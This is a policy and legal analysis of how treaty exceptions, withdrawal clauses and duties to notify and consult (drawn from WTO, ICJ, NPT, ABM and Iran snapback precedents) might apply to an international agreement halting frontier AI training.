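The United States wants members to change how panels read the article. In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed an interpretation that would leave security judgments to governments but offer a remedy to states harmed by them. Under the proposal, as quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, an injured state would bring a "non-violation" claim. It would argue that a measure, even if lawful, has taken away a benefit it could reasonably expect from the agreement. If it wins, the other government may keep the measure, but the two sides should agree on compensation or another adjustment to restore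 the balance. Such claims are hard to win, as the blog's 2022 post notes, partly because the complainant must show that it could not have anticipated the measure.

In December 2025 the Trump administration asked WTO members for a shared understanding that would prevent "second-guessing" of security decisions. USTR argued that only a government can assess what its security interests are, whether they are essential and what action it considers necessary. Panels already leave most of this to governments, and the main disagreement is over who decides whether there is an emergency.

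The United States addressed that point in March 2026, in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*. Under its proposed interpretation, each member would determine for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the circumstances listed in the article is present. If a state invoked the article, a panel would only "note the invocation". The paper's section on security does not mention non-violation claims, and the blog raises the question of whether the Trump administration still supports them.

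The main American argument is that litigation over security is futile, because no government will withdraw a measure it believes it needs. The record partly supports this. The United States refused to comply with the rulings against it, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar settled only after restoring relations. But the panels' reports gave other governments an independent assessment of each defense, which they would lose if panels could only note that a state had raised one.

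The historical argument, that the United States' position has been clear for more than 70 years, is weaker. The panel in Russia's case cited a study of the American delegation's internal records from 1947, when the delegation was divided. A War Department representative wanted each state to have independent power to interpret the exception. Others feared that this would let countries escape the whole agreement, and one preferred to abandon the project. The delegation voted for the view that a state could judge whether a measure was necessary, but not whether the other conditions were met. Three weeks later an American delegate told other governments that an exception for anything related to security "would permit anything under the sun". The delegate also said that a state harmed by a valid security measure could seek redress, which resembles the 2024 proposal.

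Other members have mostly supported some review. At the 2019 meeting, the EU argued that governments need some discretion but that unlimited discretion would invite abuse, and Australia and Mexico also accepted the panel's authority. China had urged the panel to use "extreme caution" but agreed that it could review Russia's defense. In the Saudi case, only Bahrain and the United States told the panel that the whole exception was self-judging. Some members have compared self-judging security claims to the way countries declare themselves "developing" to get special treatment, a practice the United States wants to end. USTR replied that, unlike development, a nation's essential security interests cannot be measured.

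Members had not adopted the 2024 proposal when the United States made its new request in March 2026. A formal interpretation needs the support of three quarters of the 166 members, or about 125. Members normally try to decide by consensus, which the EU alone could prevent.

### What other tribunals have done

The American proposal has a precedent. In May 1985 the United States imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua. It agreed to a GATT panel only if the panel would not examine whether its security defense was valid. In 1986 the panel reported that it could find the United States neither in compliance with GATT nor in breach of it.

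The ICJ ruled on the same embargo that year, in *Nicaragua v. United States*, under a bilateral treaty of friendship. The treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests but, unlike GATT, did not contain the words "it considers". Because of that difference, the Court decided for itself whether the embargo was necessary. It saw no evidence of how Nicaragua's policies had become a threat to American security by May 1985, and found that the embargo breached the treaty. In 2003 it again judged necessity for itself when it ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. But the United States rejected the Nicaragua judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for it to comply.

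States have also tried to judge for themselves whether a court may hear a case. When the United States accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1946, it excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America". Lawyers call this the Connally reservation, after the senator who proposed it. France had a similar reservation when it sued Norway over the repayment of loans. A state can rely on the limits in its opponent's acceptance, so Norway invoked France's reservation, and the Court dismissed the case in 1957 (Norwegian Loans). Lauterpacht, by then a judge of the Court, wrote separately that the reservation was invalid, because a state that decides for itself whether it is bound has accepted no legal obligation. The majority did not rule on that question, which neither side had raised. France later gave up the reservation. In 1960, the United States dropped a case against Bulgaria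 over a shot-down airliner after Bulgaria invoked the Connally reservation.

In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the ICJ reviewed a state's use of a self-judging clause, though only lightly. Djibouti had asked for the file of a French investigation into the death of a French judge, Bernard Borrel. A treaty between the two states allowed either to refuse such a request if it "considers" that compliance would harm its security or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents. The Court held that France had wide discretion but had to use it in good faith, and it accepted that France's reason was one the treaty allowed. It did not decide whether handing over the file would have harmed France. It found, however, that France had broken a separate duty to tell Djibouti its reasons.

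### A case about chips

The WTO dispute closest to AI, DS615, concerns the chips used to train it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and equipment for making them. China requested consultations, the first stage of a WTO case, on 12 December, three days after the steel rulings. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security. No panel has ruled on it.

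If one did, the United States might not have to prove an emergency. It could rely on the part of Article XXI(b) that covers goods traded "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". The panel in Russia's case said that "relating to" requires a close and genuine relationship between a measure and its aim, and that a tribunal can judge this objectively. It would be hard to decide how far the exception reaches when a civilian company buys chips that its country's army could also use. The same question would arise if state A stopped selling chips to state B because it suspected B of breaking an AI halt, and defended itself under Article XXI(b). If the panel ruled against A, A could still keep the ruling from being adopted by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

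### Two clauses for an AI halt

An exception in a halt treaty could leave everything to the state that invokes it. The 2018 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada comes close to this, because its security exception keeps the words "it considers necessary" but drops GATT's list of circumstances. A version for AI might read:

> Nothing in this Agreement prevents a Party from training any model that it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests.

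Suppose A resumes training under this clause because it believes B has cheated. If the treaty gives a court jurisdiction, the court could ask whether A's government really held that belief, which security interest it had in mind, and whether the new model could plausibly protect that interest. It could not ask whether B had cheated or whether A needed the model, so A could win even if B had kept its word. The plausibility test would exclude very little, since almost any frontier model has some military or intelligence use, though it might exclude a model built only to generate films. If the treaty also followed the American proposal of 2026, the court could not ask even the first three questions.

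A reviewable clause would remove the words "it considers" and name the facts that A must prove:

> A Party may resume training for up to 60 days if another Party has trained a model in breach of this Agreement and if resuming is necessary to protect its essential security interests. The Tribunal decides whether these conditions hold and may order the Party to stop. Its orders take effect immediately, and an appeal does not suspend them.

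Here the court could ask what B trained, when, and whether the treaty forbade it. It could also ask whether an inspection or a ban on chip sales would have protected A well enough, and whether A's own training run was larger than it needed. A would lose if it had made an honest mistake about B.

A treaty could also follow GATT more closely, with the court deciding whether B had cheated and A deciding what response was necessary. But once the panel in Russia's case found that there was an emergency, it required only a plausible link between the emergency and the measures taken. If a halt treaty used the same rule, one small violation by B might free A to train almost anything.

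A court would have difficulty getting evidence under any version that let it examine B's conduct. Article XXI(a) of GATT allows a state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and Russia cited it when Ukraine demanded a fuller explanation. If a halt treaty copied that provision, A could accuse B without showing its intelligence, and B could refuse to open its data centers. The drafters could instead provide for secret hearings, or let the court draw conclusions against a party that withheld evidence.

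The self-judging version will appeal to a government that trusts its own intelligence more than it trusts a court, but it would give B the same right. B could resume training by claiming to suspect A, much as Norway used France's own reservation against France. The reviewable version avoids this only if the tribunal is fast. The panel in Russia's case issued its report about two and a half years after Ukraine began the dispute, and a tribunal that slow would rule long after A's 60 days ended.

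## What happens when a state invokes its right to leave a treaty?

A government that does not want to defend its conduct before a tribunal can leave the treaty instead. Once the notice period ends, the treaty no longer restricts that government. In the best-known arms control cases, other governments complained or retaliated, but nobody forced the departing state to stay.

The most debated exit right is Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The NPT recognizes five nuclear powers. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

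### Article X phrase by phrase

A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject matter have endangered its country's "supreme interests". The treaty defines none of these terms.

An "extraordinary" event must at least be out of the ordinary. Some lawyers would also require that the parties did not foresee it or thought it very unlikely. But Evans (2021) points out in *Going, Going, Gone?* that many governments at the negotiations thought another party's failure to comply could justify leaving, and such a failure is foreseeable. The negotiators did not try to narrow the term.

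The grievance must relate to the treaty's "subject matter", which excludes an ordinary trade dispute, for example. Nuclear threats, a neighbor's weapons program or the nuclear powers' failure to disarm would all qualify. "Supreme interests" is usually taken to mean national security.

The words "if it decides" in Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) leave the judgment to the departing state, much as "which it considers" does in a trade treaty's security clause. Article X also calls withdrawal a right that a party has "in exercising its national sovereignty", and it creates no body to review the decision. The only legal limit is good faith, and Kirgis (2003) notes in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that the NPT has no procedure for checking whether a state has acted in good faith.

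The departing state must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council. This gives them time to persuade it to stay or to prepare for its absence. Kirgis reads the requirement as a promise, not a condition of a valid exit, so a state that leaves early has still left the treaty, though it may owe compensation to any state harmed by the short notice. Kirgis admits that, arguably, the exit takes effect only after three months.

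The notice of withdrawal must include a statement of the events that the state "regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests". The word "regards" lets the state decide for itself which events qualify, so it must state its claim but does not have to prove it.

The NPT's withdrawal clause grew out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but added a reference to the Security Council and a required statement of reasons. According to Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, Brazil objected during the negotiations that these additions would limit the right to leave. The Soviet delegate answered that the treaty's effectiveness was linked to the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Bunn had served on the American delegation to those talks.

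### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and agreed to inspections in 1992. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, which North Korea refused. On 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, citing American military exercises with South Korea and bias at the IAEA. The IAEA's board found on 1 April that North Korea had broken its inspection agreement.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Russia issued a joint statement questioning whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty, and Bunn and Rhinelander report that the other permanent members could not persuade China to support anything stronger. On 11 June, a day before the exit was due to take effect, North Korea announced after talks with the United States that it would suspend its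 withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary". The notice period had partly served its purpose by giving the two governments time to negotiate. But North Korea now claimed a "unique status" under the treaty and allowed only limited inspections. A deal with the United States in October 1994 restrained its production of plutonium, a material used in nuclear weapons.

The arrangement collapsed in late 2002. American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium program, which it later denied. In December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals at its nuclear facilities, disabled surveillance equipment and ordered the inspectors out, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*.

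On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect automatically and immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. Its statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*, blamed American hostility and described the IAEA as a tool of American policy. It also denied that North Korea intended to produce nuclear weapons.

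One day was enough if North Korea had only paused its notice in 1993, because one day of the notice period remained. If it had taken the notice back, it needed to give a new one and wait another three months. Article X does not mention pausing a notice. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, responded to the announcement by saying that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months.

The United States, France and Britain condemned North Korea's announcement that it was leaving the treaty, and Russia, Japan and Australia expressed serious concern. The White House spokesman treated the exit as less important than North Korea's reported admission that it had already been violating the treaty. The Security Council took no action beyond a statement of concern in April. Bunn and Rhinelander suspect that China and the United States could not agree.

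The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. After a second test in 2009, the Council demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty. Evans takes the demand to return as an implicit admission that North Korea had left, but the demand to retract the announcement could equally mean that the Council did not regard the matter as settled.

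The other parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never fully settled the status of North Korea's withdrawal. They do not recognize it as legally valid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, which covers the treaty's 2026 review conference. Yet North Korea has remained outside the treaty for more than twenty years. Refusing to recognize its exit has preserved a legal claim against it but has not brought back the inspectors.

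### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States followed the procedure when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited defenses against long-range missiles. The treaty's exit clause was similar, but it required six months' notice and gave the Security Council no role. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the exit took effect on 13 June 2002.

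The American note gave reasons but did not accuse Russia of a breach. It pointed out that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia had become cooperative. It also warned that states and other groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles.

Lawyers have criticized these reasons. One, whose analysis Evans discusses, thought the Soviet collapse came too long before 2001 to count as a good-faith reason, but accepted that new threats from hostile states and terrorists might count. Another found the threats too vague and doubted that the spread of missiles was part of the treaty's subject. Evans reasonably rejects the latter objection, because a treaty about missile defense is also about the missiles the defense must stop.

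Russia did not dispute the United States' right to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but it responded by abandoning START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had not yet entered into force. The comparison with North Korea suggests that governments care less about the quality of a state's reasons than about procedure, who is leaving and what it will do next. The American reasons were open to criticism, but the United States was already a recognized nuclear power and had given full notice. North Korea had just expelled inspectors and was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from acquiring nuclear weapons.

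In February 2019 the United States gave notice that it would leave another treaty with the same kind of clause, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. This time it alleged a breach, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Russia denied the accusation and suspended its own obligations the day the United States gave notice. The exit took effect on 2 August, and less than three weeks later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the treaty had banned. Russia argued that such a quick test proved bad faith. The test at least shows that a state can prepare during the notice period for what it plans to do afterward.

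### Iran's debate in 2026

Iran has threatened to leave the NPT several times since 2018, when the United States withdrew from an agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program and restored sanctions. The threats became more serious after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026.

In September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) withdrawal bill to parliament's Presiding Board (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). Many lawmakers wanted to fast-track the bill and argued that membership would bring Iran "nothing but losses" (John, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026). Later that month, deputy speaker Ali Nikzad said parliament would consider withdrawal and examine its international implications (Israel National News, *Iranian official*, 2026).

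Iran's debate over leaving the NPT continued in November. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that a lawmaker named Qashqavi questioned whether the treaty was still relevant after attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. According to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026), Ebrahim Azizi, the head of parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November that lawmakers had drafted and registered several withdrawal bills. He added that parliament was ready to act urgently once the country's authorities agreed. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had earlier said that Iran might leave if the fighting resumed.

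Under Article X, the three months start only when Iran notifies the other parties and the Security Council, and a bill does not count as that notice. By late November, there was no report that Iran had given notice, so it remained bound by the treaty. If its leaders do decide to leave, attacks on nuclear facilities would be a stronger reason than sanctions, which Evans doubted were connected to the treaty's subject. Other governments could also verify attacks more easily than the hostile intentions that North Korea alleged. Rezaei's condition also lets Iran use the threat of leaving to try to discourage another attack, by keeping the bills ready.

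### Can other states reject the reasons?

Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), other states can dispute a government's reasons for leaving, but they cannot veto its exit. Evans and Kirgis both conclude that the departing state decides whether the conditions for withdrawal exist. The United States took a similar view in 2007, when it told other NPT parties that the treaty gave them no power to stop a withdrawal even if they thought the reasons frivolous.

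Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the right to leave is nevertheless conditional, because the drafters included the Security Council for a purpose. In their view, the Council can delay or prevent an exit that threatens international peace, impose sanctions, or make the state give up nuclear equipment it obtained as a party to the treaty.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The Council's power comes from the UN Charter and depends on whether the withdrawal threatens peace, not on whether the state's reasons are good. The Council could therefore act against a state that had followed Article X exactly, or do nothing about one that had lied. It less clearly has the power to order a state to remain a party, and Evans notes an argument that even asking North Korea to rejoin exceeded the Council's powers. Because permanent members can veto Council action, Bunn and Rhinelander's safeguard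 would be useful only against a small state without a permanent member to protect it, and not against the United States or China.

### Making exit cost more

North Korea's exit prompted several proposals that would keep the right to withdraw but make using it less attractive. In 2004 Germany proposed that a state should remain responsible for breaches it committed as a member. This would add little to existing law, since leaving a treaty does not normally erase liability for past violations, but it would make clear that a state can't escape an investigation by withdrawing.

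Germany also wanted to deny the right to leave to any state that was in breach of the treaty or alleged to be. Blocking exit on an allegation alone would let an accuser trap a rival in the treaty without proving anything. Under a related proposal, a state could leave only after inspections showed that it had complied. That is fairer, but a state determined to hide something could expel the inspectors, as North Korea did.

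France proposed that a departing state give up the use of nuclear materials, equipment and technology it acquired as a member. The reasoning is that suppliers provided them only because the state had promised to use them peacefully under inspection. Equipment is easier to recover than knowledge, but someone would still have to collect it from an unwilling government.

Bunn and Rhinelander suggested that the Security Council announce in advance that it would assess any withdrawal. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* points out that, by North Korea's count, the Council had only one day to react in 2003. An automatic meeting would spare governments a fight over whether to discuss a withdrawal, but it would not remove the veto.

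Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left the NPT, returned to the problem in 2020. He accepted that nobody could deny states the right to leave but thought other governments could prepare measures to dissuade them. Ford, who recounts these proposals, blames the lack of progress on inaction rather than a shortage of ideas. Withdrawal was on the agenda again at the 2026 review conference, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. A major cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran over wording about Iran, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

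### Leaving an AI halt

Suppose the halt between states A and B has an exit clause modeled on Article X, and A suspects that B is secretly training a forbidden model. If A resumes training at once, citing a breach by B, it acts unlawfully if its suspicion is wrong. If A instead gives notice and waits three months, it can leave lawfully even if B has complied, provided that A's suspicion is honest. A would not be liable for its mistake, but the halt would still end.

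The clause would also be easy to invoke. A rival's new model, a surprising research result or a leaked memo could each count as an extraordinary event related to AI, and the field changes so quickly that A would usually be able to cite one.

Three months is a long time in AI training. A rough calculation shows how soon a state could pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and that training achieves 40% of this. With $N$ chips running for $t$ seconds, the total computation is

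$$C = 0.4 \times 10^{15} \times N \times t.$$

| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Total after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |

With 100,000 chips, A could do about 300 times the permitted computation before its notice expired, and more with newer chips. This training would be illegal, because the treaty binds A until the last day of the notice period. But if A concealed the training, or expelled the inspectors first, it could leave the treaty with a finished model. North Korea's first nuclear test came more than three and a half years after it announced its withdrawal, which gave other governments time to respond, though they used it poorly. They might have no such time after a state left an AI halt.

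An honest A would wait out the three-month notice period before training, but it could meanwhile collect data, write software and install chips, and then pass the limit within hours of leaving. B could partly offset this by giving its own notice the day after A's, which would free it to train one day after A. Proper notice therefore gives A little advantage by itself. The danger is that A prepared in secret before giving notice, or that it trains during the notice period.

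The treaty could reduce that danger by keeping inspectors in place and large clusters of chips sealed until the exit takes effect. It should also say whether a state can suspend its notice. If A could suspend its notice on day 89 and resume it years later, as North Korea claimed to do, B would from then on have only one day's warning of A's exit. A simple rule would require a state that suspends its notice to start the notice period again from the beginning.

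Some proposals for discouraging withdrawal from the NPT would work better for an AI treaty than others. A could remain liable for illegal training it did before it left, but B would have to prove that the training happened. Suppliers could demand the return of chips that A had received as a benefit of membership. A trained model would be harder to recover because A could copy it, and B could not easily confirm that A had deleted every copy. A meeting could automatically follow within a day of A's withdrawal notice, but the veto would limit what it could decide.

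### Would an exit clause make states more willing to join?

An exit clause probably makes a state more willing to accept limits on itself, but it also makes the state rely less on the promises of others. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) report that the United States told the NPT negotiators it needed such a clause to get the treaty through the Senate, though they find the reason for this unclear. A government unsure how dangerous AI will become may insist on the same protection.

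The NPT shows that a treaty with an exit clause can have nearly universal membership. It had 188 parties when North Korea announced its withdrawal, and no state had left in the previous 33 years. But most of those states had no plan to build nuclear weapons, and the treaty could survive without North Korea. An AI halt would depend on the few states that can train frontier models. If one of them left, the others would have little reason to stay, so the halt would be more like the ABM Treaty, which ended when the United States withdrew.

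B's decision to join would then depend on how long it expected A to stay and how far behind it might be if A left. A longer notice period would give B more time to detect illegal training and prepare its own exit. But it would also make A wait longer to leave if A believed B was cheating, so A might refuse to sign, or might resume training in secret. Three months may be too short for inspectors to search a large country's data centers, but a government that fears losing a seven-month lead is unlikely to accept a year's notice.

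## Do duties to notify, consult and give reasons restrain states?

Duties to notify, consult and give reasons restrain states modestly, and mainly when a government wants the agreement to survive. The state invoking the agreement's terms still makes the final decision. For example, the NPT's notice period gave other states no power to overrule North Korea's decision to withdraw in 1993, but it left time for talks.

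If A must notify B and explain itself before it resumes training, B has time to answer and A's own officials have time to find a mistake. A's reason also goes on record, so A cannot easily switch to another later, and other governments and any court that hears the case can compare it with what they know. In *Djibouti v. France*, the ICJ accepted France's refusal but faulted it for not giving Djibouti its reasons. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the Court noted that the United States had not reported its use of force to the Security Council, as the UN Charter requires of a state acting in self-defense. The Court thought that failing to report could indicate that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defense.

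### Consulting without a veto

The classic ruling on consultation concerns Lac Lanoux, a lake in the French Pyrenees whose water reaches Spain through the River Carol. France wanted to dam the lake, raise its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres and divert water toward another river to generate electricity. A tunnel would return an equal amount of water to the Carol before it crossed the border. Spain argued that France needed its agreement to build the project.

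The arbitral tribunal in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) rejected that argument. A duty to obtain Spain's agreement would have given Spain a veto over the use of French territory, and the tribunal would accept such a heavy limit on sovereignty only on clear and convincing evidence. But an 1866 agreement between the two countries required France to give notice and to safeguard interests on both sides. The tribunal said that France had to consider Spain's interests in good faith and could not avoid giving notice by deciding for itself that its project was harmless. A state could face sanctions if it broke off talks without justification, delayed them abnormally or systematically refused to consider the other side's proposals.

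Over years of talks, France first offered compensation without returning any water, then offered to return some, and in 1954 offered to return all of it. In 1956 it proposed timing the flow to suit Spanish farmers, but Spain refused to discuss any plan that diverted the lake. The tribunal found that France had done enough. Consultation may not fully explain the concessions, because the French electricity company had already proposed returning all the water in 1950.

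The award also bears on whether B must stop work while A's accusation is pending. According to the tribunal, a state does not have to suspend an activity merely because another state disputes its right to carry it out, unless it has promised to. France had made such a promise in 1949, without an end date, and the two governments later disagreed about how long it lasted and what it covered. The tribunal decided that the promise had lapsed once the joint commission of engineers set up at the same time had proved useless. When France agreed to a new commission in 1955, it set a limit of three months. If the drafters of a halt treaty want B to pause during an inquiry, they must therefore write that duty into the treaty and fix the length of the pause.

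Spain also feared that the works would enable France to cut off Spain's water. The arbitrators answered that no general rule forbids a state from acquiring the means to violate its obligations. By the same reasoning, B could build a data center large enough for forbidden training without violating the halt, unless the treaty also limited data centers.

### Notice before ending a treaty

Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets a procedure for a state that wants to end or suspend a treaty, for instance because of a material breach. The state must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why. If none of them objects within a set period, normally at least three months, it may go ahead. If one does, they must seek a solution by peaceful means such as negotiation or arbitration. If they haven't found a solution after twelve months, either side can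 usually start conciliation, whose result does not bind them. The state can revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect.

The convention allows a shorter period "in cases of special urgency" but does not define that phrase. A government that suspected a rival of training a dangerous model would almost certainly rely on this exception.

A dated notice lets a court check whether a state's grounds for acting existed when it gave notice. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that it would terminate its Danube treaty with Czechoslovakia six days later, partly because Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the river. The ICJ ruled in 1997 that the notice was premature because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the river, and so had not yet committed the breach that Hungary complained of. Hungary could not rely on later events to justify the notice, but the ruling came five years after the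 notice was given.

Trade law requires much less. In April 1982, during the Falklands War, the European Community, Canada and Australia stopped imports from Argentina. Argentina then pressed GATT's members to clarify the security exception. GATT's *Decision Concerning Article XXI of the General Agreement* (1982) provides that governments should inform other members "to the fullest extent possible" of trade measures they take for security reasons. It sets no deadline, requires no explanation and preserves each state's right to withhold sensitive information. Affected members keep their full rights, including the right to complain. A government can comply by announcing an import ban, even though its trading partners would notice the ban without an announcement.

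### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union went further by creating a Standing Consultative Commission under their first strategic arms agreements of 1972, which limited missile defenses and launchers for long-range missiles. A delegation from each country met there in private to discuss suspected violations, but the commission could not overrule either government. Each side judged the other's compliance for itself, using its own satellites and other sensors (Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*).

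One question the two sides resolved was a Soviet delay in dismantling old launchers. The Soviet Union could put some new submarine missiles into service only if it dismantled older launchers on schedule, and by early 1976 it had fallen behind on 41 of them. According to a State Department report printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the United States was about to raise the matter when Soviet officials admitted the delay. They promised to finish by 1 June and to start no more sea trials of submarines with replacement launchers until then, and they kept both promises.

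The United States also gave way on a Soviet complaint. From 1973 it placed shelters of about 2,700 square feet over missile silos during construction work, and the Soviet Union objected that they hid the silos from its satellites. The United States insisted that the shelters were only for protection against the weather, but it cut their size by almost half and stopped using them in 1979. In private, a government could remove the cause of a suspicion without admitting wrongdoing.

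The same report describes a false alarm that American analysts caught before it led to an accusation. In 1975 they examined signs that the Soviet Union might be using lasers to blind American satellites, and concluded that the cause was several large fires along broken gas pipelines. A rule that requires a government to assemble its evidence before it acts encourages this kind of check.

The commission failed to resolve a dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defense. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland. When the United States raised it in the commission in 1983, the Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty allowed. Three members of Congress who visited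 the site in 1987 doubted this, and Soviet representatives in the commission conceded that the radar was poorly suited to space tracking.

Even so, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not agree to dismantle the radar until September 1989. American officials had reportedly warned that a new nuclear arms treaty would have trouble in the Senate while the dispute was unresolved. Podvig and Woolf think the commission helped by giving both sides a common understanding of the facts, but they say the radar was dismantled largely because Soviet leaders wanted further treaties. The United States could safely wait six years because the radar had little military value, whereas a state that suspected a rival of training a superintelligence could not safely wait that long.

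Consultation can also lead two governments to excuse a breach. In 2007 Russia tested a missile that it declared a new type. It was essentially an existing missile with more warheads, which the START treaty would normally have forbidden. Russia and the United States agreed to tell the missiles apart by a red box attached to the new one's container. That kept the treaty going, but if A and B made a similar arrangement about a forbidden AI model, the model would still endanger other countries.

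### Travel restrictions during COVID-19

The International Health Regulations provide a broader test of whether states give reasons when they must, since most governments faced the same duty within a few months in 2020. Article 43 lets a state go beyond World Health Organization (WHO) recommendations during an outbreak, as long as its measures don't restrict traffic more than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well. A state that refuses entry to travelers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must send the WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours of introducing the measure (WHO fact sheet, 2020).

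In early February 2020, the WHO had identified 72 states that were restricting travel because of the new coronavirus, but only 23 of them had officially reported their restrictions, so at most 23 had also justified them. These figures cover only the beginning of the pandemic, but that was when governments were making their first decisions and an explanation would have been most useful.

The WHO can ask a state to reconsider a measure and can name states publicly, though the effect of naming them is uncertain. It cannot suspend a measure or penalize a government for silence. The WHO's *Additional health measures in relation to the COVID-19 outbreak, 2 August 2023* (2023) listed eight states, including Liberia and Tuvalu, that still required vaccination for entry, contrary to the regulations. That was only one fewer than in June, although the WHO had ended the international emergency in May.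 Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026) still lists the 48-hour duty.

States had little reason to report a border closure, because it took effect whether or not they did. A halt treaty could avoid this weakness by making a response unlawful until the state has given notice.

### The Iran snapback

Under the "snapback" in Security Council Resolution 2231, one state's notice could bring back UN sanctions on Iran. The resolution lifted those sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear program, which Iran had accepted in a 2015 deal with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

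A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but under this process it could veto the resolution needed to stop them. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, while Britain or France could start the process and then veto any attempt to halt it.

The United States tried to use the snapback on 20 August 2020, two years after it left the deal. It argued that it could still give notice because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, and the Council's president did not put a resolution to a vote. The United States declared in September that the sanctions had returned, but the UN did not restore them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The rule that only a participant could give notice restrained even a permanent member, because almost no other state accepted the US reading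 of it.

The three European participants succeeded in 2025. The rules in the table follow the account by Security Council Report (2025), an organization that tracks the Council's work.

| Step | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute procedure | The deal's participants have up to 35 days to settle the issue | The Europeans relied on a procedure they had started in January 2020 |
| Notice | A participant notifies the Council | France, Germany and the United Kingdom did so on 28 August |
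| Vote | If no member proposes keeping the sanctions lifted within ten days, the president must | On 19 September the proposal received four of the nine votes it needed |
| Deadline | The old sanctions return after 30 days | The period ended on 27 September without a resolution |

The proposal fell five votes short, so no member needed to veto it. A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese attempt to extend the sanctions relief, by nine votes to four with two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*).

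Iran, Russia and China called the notice void. Russia argued that the dispute procedure had to come first, that the participants had never agreed to start it, and that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal. The Europeans replied that the deal's coordinator had confirmed the start of the procedure in 2020. The British ambassador argued that a participant's notification was "all that is required", according to UN News (2025).

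The disagreement continued after the deadline. The UN Secretariat notified governments on 28 September that the old resolutions applied again, and Iran objected. In October, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council's involvement had ended with it. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records that both sides still held their positions in late November and December.

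None of the letters summarized in that document disputes the nuclear facts. The IAEA had reported that Iran enriched uranium to 60%, when the deal allowed 3.67%, and held nearly 50 times the permitted stockpile. Governments still disagreed about who was entitled to give notice and whether those who gave it had followed the required steps. A halt treaty should settle both points in its text, because A and B will already be disputing the facts.

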